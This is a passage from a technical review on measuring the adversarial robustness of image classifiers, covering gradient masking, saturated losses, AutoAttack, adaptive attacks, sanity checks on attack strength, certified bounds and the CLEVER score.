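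| Training attack | Starting point | Step size | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Single step | Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Single step | Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Single step | Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | – | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two collapsed networks classify clean images as well as the others do, so ordinary accuracy does not distinguish them. But every image they classify correctly lies within 8/255 of the decision boundary.

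Wong and colleagues suspect that the training perturbations are too uniform. A single step from the original image changes each value by either zero or the full ε, so the network never trains on anything in between. If they are right, the measured distance could depend greatly on how an evaluator searches for it. A scan from short steps to long ones could find a label change at half of ε, whereas bisection might stop at once because the longest step doesn't change the label.

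Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead attribute the benefit of random starts to shorter perturbations. This fits the last single-step row of the table, where training with a random start and a long step still collapsed. It also fits *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023), which reports that training from the original image with a small step of 4/255 does not collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that random starts do not solve the problem at larger perturbation sizes. At 16/255, training with random starts reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for training on PGD itself.

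Random starts may only postpone the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), they delayed it from the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes an experiment that trained a network without random starts and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. That network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, while ordinary random-start training collapsed after about 15,000 batches. An evaluator comparing two saved versions of one network may therefore be comparing a sound version with a collapsed one, even though they have the same architecture and nearly the same training.

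Researchers are still working on this problem. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reviews more than a dozen proposed remedies, which adjust the step size, choose better starting points or add terms to the training loss. One of these terms rewards gradient alignment, the measure of local linearity from the section on single-step attacks.

But single-step training does not always produce a fragile network. Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks, one on single-step attacks with random starts and one on PGD, and checked both with an exact solver at an L∞ size of 0.1. The verified robust accuracy was 96.8% for single-step training and 96.7% for PGD training. Accuracy under a PGD attack was 97.53% and 97.66%, which overestimated robustness by a percentage point or less in both cases.

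### Gradients that vanish, shatter or vary at random

An operation built into a model can also mask its gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner sort the causes into three types. Gradients vanish or explode when they pass through a very long computation. They shatter when an operation such as rounding has no useful derivative. They become stochastic when the model changes its input or itself at random. Athalye and colleagues found masked gradients in seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

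Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time with an attack that needs no gradients, called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). It changes every input value by a small amount h, up or down at random, then makes the opposite change, and compares the two losses. With v for the random list of +1s and −1s, the estimate of the gradient is

g = v · [L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / 2h

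The attack averages many such estimates and then takes a step. Because h is finite, fine ripples that make the true gradient point the wrong way may not affect the estimate. In the one-value example above, the slope at zero is −1, but h = 0.05 gives an estimate of +1.38, which points towards the boundary.

They used SPSA or a better-designed gradient attack on several published defences, all in the L∞ norm.

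| Defence | Dataset and size | Obstacle to gradients | Accuracy, original type of attack | Accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | No derivative | 15% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Vanishing | 75% | About 10% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | Random | 36% | About 1% |
| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2/255 | None | 75% | 0% |
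| Training on PGD attacks | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | None | 47% | 47% |

JPEG compression rounds values, so the compressed image does not change smoothly with the original. PixelDefend uses a model of natural images to make an input more typical before classification, and the gradient vanishes when backpropagated through that long procedure. SPSA avoids both problems because it uses only forward passes.

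The original evaluation of random resizing attacked the average over 21 fixed combinations of size and padding. A perturbation that works for those 21 may fail for the next random combination. Uesato and colleagues instead drew a new combination at each step, so that over many steps the attack followed the gradient of the average margin.

The denoising network did not mask its gradients. Its developers had tested it with perturbations computed on the undefended classifier. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell from 75% to zero.

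Against the network trained on PGD attacks, SPSA was weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 51% rather than 47%. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. This suggests that the network's gradients are informative, although the failure of a second attack doesn't prove it. Checking with SPSA takes a lot of computation, because gradient-free attacks are orders of magnitude less efficient than PGD.

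### A saturated loss

Attacks can also fail because the loss function is flat where the attack starts, even if the network's scores vary smoothly. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, first converts scores into probabilities and then takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Its derivative with respect to each score has a simple form:

∂L/∂(score of class j) = p_j − 1{j is the correct class}

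Suppose a network with two classes scores the correct class 12 points above the other. The wrong class has a probability of about e⁻¹², or 0.000006, so the derivatives are small but usable. Multiplying every score by 10 changes no labels or boundary distances, but it lowers the wrong class's probability to e⁻¹²⁰, or about 10⁻⁵². Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero and the correct class's probability to one, which makes both derivatives exactly zero.

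When the correct class's logit exceeds the others by so much that the computed probabilities round to exactly zero and one, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero. FGSM then has no direction to step in, and PGD started from the same point stays there however many steps it takes. Restarts help only if a random move within ε reduces the gap between the logits enough that the probabilities no longer round to zero and one. Otherwise, the attack finds no adversarial example, and the evaluator counts the input as robust.

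The margin, the difference between the two scores, does not saturate in this way. Multiplying all scores by 10 makes the margin's gradient ten times as long but leaves its direction unchanged. Uesato and colleagues used the margin in their attacks for the related reason that scores respond more linearly to the input than probabilities do.

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) report results that fit this explanation in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. They tested a network trained on L2 attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, comparing PGD on the loss function with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the margin. As the L2 size of the perturbation grew from 0.75 to 1.0 to 1.25, estimated robust accuracy under 40-step PGD fell only from 38.2% to 35.8% to 33.6%. Under Carlini–Wagner with 100,000 iterations, it fell from 32.4% to 20.4% to 11.4%.

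More starting points hardly improved PGD, which still estimated 30.2% at size 1.25 with 10,000 random starts per image. A loss that is flat around about a third of the images would produce this result, because every restart would run into the same problem. But the experiment does not isolate the cause, and PGD's step length of ε/4 may have contributed.

### AutoAttack and later re-evaluations

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 as a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. Two of the attacks are Auto-PGD with different losses. One loss is cross-entropy, and the other is the margin divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, so that multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect. The remaining attacks are FAB and Square Attack, a random search that uses the scores but no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks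 fail.

AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 models from published papers. In all but one case, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. The original evaluations had used many different attacks and settings, so their errors varied in size, which made comparisons of defences across papers unreliable.

A standard set of attacks can still miss label changes when a defence works in an unusual way. Also in 2020, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks by hand for each of thirteen defences from leading conferences. They defeated all thirteen, even though the developers had already tried to tailor attacks to their own defences. An AutoAttack result is therefore still an upper bound on robust accuracy, though usually a much closer one than a developer's own test with a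 single attack.

### Strong attacks that miss most label changes

Attacks that use a lot of computation can also make large errors. Croce and colleagues developed an attack that searches a ReLU network one linear region at a time, where a linear region is an area in which no unit switches on or off. The attack starts from a point that already has a different label from the input. Within the region around that point, it finds the place closest to the input where the label changes, then samples a new region near the best solution so far. It repeats this up to 500 times from each of five starting points.

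The table gives estimated robust accuracy at an L2 perturbation size of 2.0 for three MNIST networks with the same architecture, again on 500 images. Two were trained on PGD attacks, one in L2 and one in L∞.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained in L2 | Trained in L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.8% | 79.0% | 91.8% |
| PGD, one start | 10.6% | 69.8% | 81.2% |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 2.8% | 67.2% | 53.6% |
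| Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 0.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| Linear-region attack | 0.2% | 68.0% | 3.2% |

The attacks roughly agree on the ordinary network and, apart from DeepFool, on the L2-trained one. On the L∞-trained network, every established attack overestimates robust accuracy by at least 50 points. Interpolating between the tested perturbation sizes gives this network a median distance of about 2.8 with Carlini–Wagner and 1.25 with the linear-region attack. Carlini–Wagner therefore overestimates the distance by over 120%, compared with an average of 10% to 23% on the small networks with exact distances.

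Even a pool of attacks overestimated robustness. An earlier study attacked the same network with eleven methods, kept the best result for each image and found a robust accuracy of 35% at an L2 perturbation size of 1.5. The linear-region attack alone reduced this to 25.8%.

One possible cause is that the L∞-trained network approximately rounds each pixel to black or white. Tramèr and colleagues note that explicit rounding makes MNIST classifiers similarly robust in L∞ without adversarial training. Rounding cancels any change that leaves a pixel on the same side of the threshold, so it protects against small changes to all pixels. It also flattens the loss, which makes the gradient less useful to an attack. But a perturbation with an L2 size of 1.25 can change six pixels by 0.5 each, which is enough to push them across the threshold.

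*On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) argues more generally that training on multi-step attacks produces the same false robustness as single-step training, but the evidence is mixed. When training and testing both used L∞, SPSA found almost no adversarial examples that PGD had missed on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. The large error on MNIST appeared when training used L∞ and testing used L2. An attack that performs well in one norm therefore needs a separate check in another.

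On the CIFAR-10 networks in the same study, by contrast, Carlini–Wagner was never more than 1.8 points above the best estimate. DeepFool was up to 12.2 points too high, and PGD with one start up to 22.8. On 500 images and one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took less than a minute, Carlini–Wagner 55 hours and the linear-region attack 150 hours.

### How unequal bias reverses a ranking

An attack ranks two models incorrectly when it overestimates the robustness of the less robust one by enough to put it ahead. For example, suppose the input is the origin, model A changes its label at the curved boundary from the earlier sections, x₁ + 2x₂² = 1, and model B changes its label where x₁ = 0.8.

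| | Single-step distance | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (curved boundary) | 1.00 | 0.661 |
| Model B (straight boundary) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The single step puts model A 25% ahead, but model B is really 21% more robust. In general, let d_A and d_B be the mean boundary distances, with d_B the larger, and suppose the attack overestimates them by fractions a and b. The order reverses when

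(1 + a) / (1 + b) > d_B / d_A

Here the left side is 1.51 and the right side is 1.21. If the attack had overestimated both models' robustness by 51%, the left side would be 1 and the order would be correct.

Testing more inputs makes the wrong answer look more certain. Suppose every input has this geometry but at a different scale, so that the attack distances for each model have a standard deviation of half their mean. If each model is tested on a separate random sample, model A's apparent lead of 0.20 is about three times its standard error with 100 inputs per model and ten times with 1,000.

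On MNIST, a weak attack can reverse the robustness ranking of two of the three networks. At an L2 size of 2.0, PGD with one start gives 81.2% for the L∞-trained network and 69.8% for the L2-trained one, but the best attacks give 3.2% and 67.2%. DeepFool ranks the two wrongly at all five sizes in the experiment. Carlini–Wagner ranks them correctly at 2.0 but wrongly at 2.5, where it gives 53.8% for the L∞-trained network and 46.4% for the L2-trained one. At that size, the best attacks give 0.4% and 36.6%.

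PGD with 10,000 starts ranks these two networks correctly at every size, even though it overestimates the robustness of the L∞-trained one by 50 points at size 2.0. An attack can therefore rank networks correctly while its distance estimates are far from the true values. An evaluator who saw only the PGD results could not tell that the second-placed network has almost no robustness at that size.

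### Comparing groups of inputs

The same problem arises when an evaluator compares groups of inputs on one model. Nanda and colleagues checked attack estimates against exact distances on logistic regression, a linear classifier. They formed 151 groups from five image datasets, using class labels and, where available, attributes such as gender and race. For each group, they asked whether its inputs were more or less robust than the rest.

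DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner each got the direction of the robustness gap right for 125 of the 151 groups (83%). This is surprisingly low for DeepFool, which should be nearly exact on a linear classifier. Many of the mistakes could come from groups with almost no gap, where a tiny error changes the sign. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the size of the relative gap also differed from the exact value by an average of 0.17 for DeepFool and 0.19 for Carlini–Wagner.

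On five convolutional networks, the two attacks gave the same direction in 708 of 755 comparisons (94%). This is weaker evidence than the 83%, because there were no exact distances to check against and both attacks can be wrong in the same way. Both follow gradients, so a group of images with uninformative gradients could appear robust to both.

If a network is much more confident about one group than another, its loss is more likely to saturate on that group. An attack on cross-entropy will then fail more often, and the estimate will exaggerate the group's robustness. If the group really is further from the decision boundary, the estimated gap has the right direction but is too large. The attack can also create a gap where none exists, if the group only has larger scores. In a fairness audit, this second error could result in extra protection for the wrong people.

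### When a weak attack does no harm

A weak attack is enough to show that a model is fragile, because every label change it finds is real. On the ordinary MNIST network at an L2 size of 2.0, the measured robust accuracy is 10.6% under PGD with one start, 1.8% under DeepFool and 0.2% under the best attack. If the requirement is a robust accuracy of 50%, any of these results is enough to reject the network.

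A model that appears to pass needs to be tested with a strong attack, and the same applies to comparisons. If a weak attack ranks a new defence above an old one, the new defence's result is the first to check with a stronger attack. If that result drops to the old defence's level, the evidence for an improvement is gone, regardless of how the old defence would perform against a stronger attack.

Extra attack effort can also be unnecessary because the gradients are already informative. Wong and colleagues tested an ImageNet network that was trained on single-step attacks with random starts and had not collapsed. Raising the number of PGD restarts from one to ten lowered its robust accuracy from 43.46% to 43.43% at 2/255. A second network went from 30.28% to 30.18% at 4/255. When the models being compared differ by several points, a change of at most a tenth of a point doesn't justify ten times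 the computation.

A bias that is equal across models does not distort a comparison of their mean distances, but the evaluator needs evidence that it is equal. A shared architecture is not sufficient evidence, as the three MNIST networks show. A shared training run is not sufficient either if catastrophic overfitting can occur partway through.

An attack that overestimates distances equally on two networks can still reverse their ranking by robust accuracy if their robustness curves cross. In the comparison by Risse and colleagues from the first section, one CIFAR-10 network led another by 62% to 57% at 1/255 but trailed it by 32% to 43% at 4/255. If those figures are exact and the curves are straight between them, the curves cross at about 1.9/255, and the second network leads by three points at 2.5/255. If an attack overestimated every distance by 40% on both networks, the accuracies measured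 at 2.5/255 would be the true accuracies at about 1.8/255, where the first network is narrowly ahead.

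## Testing whether an attack is strong enough

An evaluator rarely knows the boundary distances but can check whether an attack has missed closer label changes. Most checks compare two runs, such as a short one and a long one, and look for a result that a properly working attack could not produce. A failed check proves that some attack distances are too large, but a passed check is weaker evidence because both runs may have missed the same points. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists many of these checks and warns that some completely ineffective defences would probably pass them all.

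### Doubling the number of steps

The simplest check is to run the attack again with twice as many steps. If the mean distance falls, the first run was too short, and the evaluator keeps doubling the number of steps until the mean levels off. For L∞ perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says gradient attacks should converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but it cites a case that needed a million steps.

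Both runs should use the same inputs. Suppose the distances have a standard deviation of 0.5 and doubling the steps lowers their mean by 0.02. With two separate samples of 100 inputs, the difference between the means has a standard error of about 0.07, which would hide the drop. With the same 100 inputs, the standard error depends only on how much the change in distance varies from input to input. If those changes have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.005, which is small enough to show the drop clearly.

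In Marro and Lombardi's comparison, doubling the number of steps would have revealed the problem with the basic iterative method, whose steps were too short for it to reach the boundary on every image. It would probably have missed the problem with their Brendel–Bethge attack, whose steps shrank during the run. Once an attack has almost stopped moving, doubling the steps barely changes the distance it finds, even if it is far from the boundary point it should have found. The evaluator should therefore vary the step length as well.

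Some errors remain no matter how many steps the attack takes or how long the steps are. On the curved boundary from the earlier sections, x₁ + 2x₂² = 1, an attack that starts exactly at the origin converges to a distance of 1.00 instead of 0.661.

### Comparing attacks with one another

An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single-step attack, because it can take the same step and then continue. If it does worse, its settings or its code are probably wrong. Plotting the loss after each step for one input helps find the cause. The loss should move in the intended direction at most steps, and if it jumps back and forth, a smaller step may help. An attack can beat a single-step attack and still be too weak. On the small MNIST networks for which exact distances are known, Carlini–Wagner easily beat FGSM but still overestimated the mean distance by 17.5%.

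A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack sees only its outputs. The white-box attack has more information, so it should find smaller perturbations. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends making this comparison input by input, because a good average can conceal a group of inputs on which only the black-box attack succeeds. Such a group is strong evidence of gradient masking. Several kinds of black-box attack are available:

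- Score-based attacks, such as SPSA, estimate gradients from the model's scores.
- Hard-label attacks use only the predicted label. They need many more queries, but a model has fewer ways to disrupt them by accident.
- Transfer attacks compute perturbations on a similar model and try them on the model under test, so masked gradients in the tested model do not affect them.
- Random search tries noise of the permitted size, and after each success looks only for smaller perturbations.

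If the white-box attack does better, the black-box attack may have been too weak to expose the problem. Current score-based attacks do badly on models that behave randomly, so both attacks can fail on such a model. Random search is weaker still in high dimensions. If one noisy copy in a billion changes the label, a million copies have only a 0.1% chance of including one.

These tests check whether the gradient attack works, so they are useful even if no real attacker would use random noise. Evaluators sometimes skip them because their assumed attacker would not use a black-box attack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), which broke a defence called Sabre by fixing one line of code, includes replies to the checklist on Sabre's behalf. The replies set aside gradient-free attacks, hard-label attacks and random noise as outside the threat model, the stated assumptions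 about what an attacker can do.

The last comparison is between limits on perturbation size. A larger limit permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so an attack's success rate should never fall as the limit grows. With no limit, it should reach 100%. At an L∞ limit of 0.5, an attack can turn any image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so a larger median distance to adversarial examples is implausible.

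FGSM fails this test on the rippled loss from the previous section, where no step length changes the label. It passes on the most sharply curved boundary in the section on single-step attacks, even though the distance it finds there is more than three times the true distance. Reaching 100% shows that the attack eventually finds the boundary, but not how much closer another part of it may be.

### Random restarts as sampling

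Restarting an attack from random points samples the places where it can end. For one input, let q be the probability that a single run finds a closer boundary point than the attack usually finds. The probability that K independent runs all miss it is

(1 − q)^K

With q = 0.05, ten runs all miss the closer point 60% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding it, the evaluator needs K ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q) runs, which is 59 for q = 0.05. For small q this is about 3/q, so q = 0.001 requires about 3,000 runs.

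*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that random starting points can reduce the size of perturbations by 10%, and that earlier work found it effective to use at least ten. But if ten runs on an input all end at the same distance, the evaluator can only rule out, at 95% confidence, that a single run has more than a 26% chance of finding a closer point. If that chance were 20%, all ten runs would still miss the point about 11% of the time.

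A plateau in the mean distance is just as ambiguous. If each run ends at 0.66 with probability q and at 1.00 otherwise, the expected best distance after K runs is 0.66 + 0.34(1 − q)^K.

| Runs | q = 0.5 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.830 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.660 | 0.864 | 0.997 |
| 20 | 0.660 | 0.782 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.660 | 0.662 | 0.968 |
| 1,000 | 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.785 |

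Doubling the number of runs from ten to twenty changes the result by less than half a percent both when q is 0.5, where the attack has found the nearest point, and when q is 0.001, where its distance is still 50% too large. Of the three values of q, only the intermediate one, 0.05, is a case where doubling the runs reveals that the distance is too large.

In practice q varies between inputs, and its average doesn't reliably predict how often repeated runs miss the closer point. Suppose q is 0.5 on half the inputs and zero on the rest, so the average is 0.25. If q were 0.25 on every input, ten runs would miss the closer point only 6% of the time, but in this case they miss it on about half the inputs. More restarts soon stop helping because q is zero on nearly all the inputs still missed, so the mean distance levels off above its true value.

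Something like this happened on the L∞-trained MNIST network in the previous section. Even with 10,000 random starts, PGD failed to find an existing label change on at least half of the images at an L2 size of 2.0. If q had been as high as 0.0003 on those images, 10,000 starts would have failed on only about 5% of them.

When q is that small, changing the attack is more promising than adding runs. Using a different loss, or starting from an image of another class, changes the distribution of the search's end points, which may make q much larger. This is another reason to combine different kinds of attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* similarly advises against running several near-identical attacks, such as PGD and the basic iterative method.

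### Indicators of attack failure

The checks so far use only an attack's final results. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) instead examines an attack's gradients and the path it takes. The paper defines six indicators, each of which detects one kind of failure and suggests a fix.

The first, unavailable gradients, triggers if the gradient at an input is exactly zero or computing it causes an error. One cause is an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding. The usual fix is to run the operation normally in the forward pass and replace its derivative with a simple approximation in the backward pass, often by treating the operation as if it left its input unchanged. Another cause is a saturated loss, which an attack can avoid by using the scores directly.

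Unstable predictions are the second sign of trouble. The test draws 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 of the input and measures how much the loss changes on average, relative to its value L₀ at the input:

V = average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / L₀, capped at 1

The indicator triggers if V is at least 10%. V averaged 41% and 100% for two defences with noisy losses, and stayed below 4% for every other model in the tests. When the indicator triggers, the fix is to average the loss over many random versions of the input or the model and follow the gradient of that average. The indicator can miss slower ripples. If a constant of 1 is added to the rippled loss from the previous section, moving by up to 0.001 changes the loss by only about 0.1%, so the indicator doesn't trigger even though the gradient still points the wrong way.

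The third indicator, silent success, detects attacks that return the last point on their path instead of the best. If the predicted label changed earlier and then changed back, the evaluator records a failure even though the attack had found a valid perturbation. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks. A wrapper like the one in AttackBench fixes it.

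The same fault can make an iterative attack look weaker than a single step. According to one of the replies about Sabre, iterative attacks would outperform single-step ones if they perturbed only samples that the model still classified correctly. An attack that continues past a label change can return to the original class, but the adversarial example isn't lost if the program keeps the best point it has found.

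Incomplete optimisation, the fourth indicator, is a convergence test that needs no second run. It tracks the best loss and computes the share of the total improvement that came in the last ten steps. If the best loss improved by 1.6 over the whole run and by 0.1 in the last ten steps, the share is 6%, which is above the 1% threshold, so the attack needs more or larger steps. On a network trained to have a saturated loss, the share was zero because the attack could not move. The original evaluation reported 95% robust accuracy for that network, but the true figure is at most 1%.

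The fifth indicator, transfer failure, applies when an evaluator attacks a simplified copy of a model. It triggers if a perturbation changes the label on the copy but not on the real model. The evaluator then has to include in the attack the parts of the model that the copy left out. To test for the sixth, unconstrained attack failure, the evaluator runs the attack with no limit on perturbation size. If the attack fails, it is probably stuck in a flat or misleading part of the loss, and a different loss function may help.

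The order of the tests saves computation. An evaluator first checks the gradients and the stability of the loss on a few inputs, because a problem with either would make a full run pointless. After the full run, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. The last test is the unconstrained attack, again on a few inputs. Pintor and colleagues used ten, which is enough to find a widespread failure. But if a failure affects 5% of inputs, a random sample of ten would miss it 60% of the time, by the same formula as for restarts.

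### What the fixes changed

Pintor and colleagues repeated the evaluations of seven defences, with 100 test inputs each, and then fixed the failures that the indicators detected. They also ran Auto-PGD with two losses. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Defence | Main fault in the original evaluation | Original | Better of two Auto-PGD runs | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Saturated loss | 95% | 0% | 1% |
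| k-winners-take-all | Noisy loss | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Noisy loss | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on nearby predictions | Steps too small | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Network with a rejection class | Steps too small | 75% | 2% | 3% |

Every original figure overestimated robust accuracy by at least 32 points. With 100 inputs, differences of one or two points in the last two columns could easily be sampling error.

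Several of the original evaluations had more than one fault. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can switch many of them on or off. The loss on this network was noisy, and for 23% of the inputs, PGD found a point that changed the label but then discarded it. The corrected evaluation averaged the loss over 2,000 noisy copies of each input, kept the best point and took more steps. Some indicators still triggered afterwards, so a better attack could probably reduce the 9% robust accuracy further.

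Two of the faults are easy to correct. The ensemble's robust accuracy fell from 48% to zero when PGD took 100 steps instead of ten. The detector's evaluation had used the raw gradient for each step, which was too small to make progress. Normalising the gradient and doubling the number of steps reduced the detector's robust accuracy from 77% to 1%.

Auto-PGD matched the repaired attack on four of the seven defences, but which loss worked depended on the model. On the distilled network, cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 99%, while a loss based on score differences reduced it to zero. On the detector, cross-entropy reduced it to 3%, while the score-difference loss left it at 68%. An evaluator who ran only one of these losses would have greatly overestimated the robustness of one of the two defences.

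None of the six indicators triggered for two networks whose original evaluations were sound, an undefended one with a robust accuracy of 0% and an adversarially trained one with 48%. Pintor and colleagues stress that such a result does not rule out a stronger attack, just as passing tests does not show that software is free of bugs.

They also used the two versions of Auto-PGD to test six published robust models, most of them from RobustBench. On every model, the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten inputs. They conclude that these evaluations are unreliable. That conclusion may be too strong for the published robust accuracies, which refer to L∞ perturbations of 8/255, because an attack that gets stuck far from the input might still work well close to it. The failures are more serious for mean distances, because the evaluator has no usable distance for the affected inputs.

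### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular model by someone who knows how that model works. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some form of adaptive evaluation, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Yet, as the previous section described, Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had worked on an earlier defence without tailoring it to the new one.

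Their own attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. They start with gradient descent on the whole model, including any preprocessing, and make the attack more complex only if this fails. If a defence has many parts, they look for the one or two it depends on. They also try different optimisers, because a black-box attack can sometimes optimise a loss whose gradients are of little use.

Most of the design work goes into the loss. It has to be easy to optimise, and it has to be consistent, which means that a better loss value always corresponds to a stronger attack. Even cross-entropy can violate the second condition. Suppose that two perturbed versions of an image give these probabilities for three classes, the first of which is the original prediction:

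- Version A: 0.40, 0.30, 0.30
- Version B: 0.45, 0.54, 0.01

Only version B has a new label. But cross-entropy is higher for version A, because it depends only on the probability of the original class, which is lower in version A. An attack that maximises cross-entropy perfectly would therefore choose version A and fail to change the label. The margin ranks the two correctly, because it is positive for version A and negative for version B.

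If a defence includes a detector for adversarial examples, the attack must also evade the detector. One method perturbs the input until its internal representation in the network matches that of a natural image from another class, so that the detector's input is close to an ordinary one.

Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that worked on all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A pool of standard attacks may be enough for a network without unusual components. A network with random preprocessing, rounding, a detector or a new activation function needs an attack that accounts for that component.

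### Certified lower bounds

All the checks so far look for smaller perturbations and can only bring the upper bound down. Certification works from below. It proves that no perturbation up to some size c(x) changes the label, so that

c(x) ≤ d(x) ≤ a(x)

If an attack finds a label change at distance 1.1 and a certificate rules out any change up to 1.0, the attack's distance is at most 10% too large. The average gap between these two bounds over a sample is the largest possible average bias of the attack on that sample, a limit that checks based only on attacks cannot provide.

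A simple certificate uses a bound on the slope of the margin. If the margin at the input is m and its gradient has a dual norm of at most L everywhere within a radius R, a perturbation of size s ≤ R can lower the margin by at most Ls. The certified distance, within which the label cannot change, is therefore the smaller of m/L and R, since the bound on the gradient may not hold beyond R. With several classes, the evaluator repeats the calculation for each alternative class and takes the smallest result.

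On the curved boundary, the margin at the origin is 1 and the steepest slope within an L2 radius R is √(1 + 16R²). A radius of 1 gives a certified distance of 1/√17, or 0.24. The largest certified distance is 0.47, which comes from a radius of 0.47. The single-step distance of 1.00 is therefore at most 113% too large, and its actual error is 51%. Judged by the certificate alone, even the exact distance of 0.661 could be up to 41% too large, because the certificate assumes the steepest slope along the whole path.

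Deep networks make this problem much worse. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends proofs over attacks where proofs are available, but notes that certification often works only for networks designed for it. A loose certificate is still correct, but it can't be used to tell a good attack from a poor one.

### The CLEVER score

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates the steepest slope by random sampling, which makes it usable on large networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compute the score for one input and one alternative class as follows:

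1. Draw 1,024 random points within a radius R of the input.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at each point and keep the largest gradient norm.
3. Repeat this to obtain 500 such maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and use its upper end point as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin at the input by this estimate, and cap the result at R.

The fourth step relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big random samples. If the gradient norm has a finite maximum, the batch maxima should follow a distribution that stops at a finite value. The reverse Weibull distribution does this. The probability that a batch maximum is below y is

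G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a

The fit estimates the end point a, which CLEVER uses, along with the shape c and the scale b. The reverse Weibull distribution passed statistical tests for nearly all images.

This takes 512,000 gradients for one class and about 4.6 million for all nine alternative classes in CIFAR-10, compared with about a hundred for a FAB run.

The weak point is the random sampling, which can miss the steepest slope. The largest sampled gradient never exceeds the true maximum, and dividing by too small a slope gives too large a distance. The fit is meant to correct for this by extrapolating, but it uses only the sampled points. In 3,072 dimensions, about 95% of points drawn uniformly from a ball lie in the outermost 0.1% of its radius, so the samples give little information about the region closer to the input.

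Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He shows that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the distance to the decision boundary, just as it makes attacks overestimate it. The clearest case is rounding, which can make the gradient zero at every sampled point. The estimated slope is then zero and the score rises to its cap, however close the boundary is.

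*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the CLEVER score is computed from raw class scores, which do not saturate, and that many random samples are likely to escape a small region of masked gradients. It acknowledges that operations without derivatives remain a concern. The reply holds for the rippled loss from the previous section. The slope of that loss at the input is −1, but random sampling would soon reach slopes close to 3, giving a CLEVER score of about 0.033, safely below the true distance of 0.096.

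Attack results can test the score directly. If the score is larger than the distance of a successful attack on the same input, the score is wrong, because the attack changed the label inside the supposedly safe radius. Weng and colleagues found such errors in L2 on at most 4% of images for two ImageNet networks. For a third, Inception v3, the score exceeded the Carlini–Wagner distance on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, usually by a small amount.

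Siedel and colleagues ran the same test on 500 CIFAR-10 images with their two combined attacks. The table covers L2 distances, and the error rate is the share of scores above the attack distance.

| Network | Samples per batch × batches | Hours | Mean score | Mean attack distance | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 × 5 | 0.25 | 0.117 | 0.146 | 37% |
| Standard | 1,024 × 500 | 18.6 | 0.090 | 0.146 | 15% |
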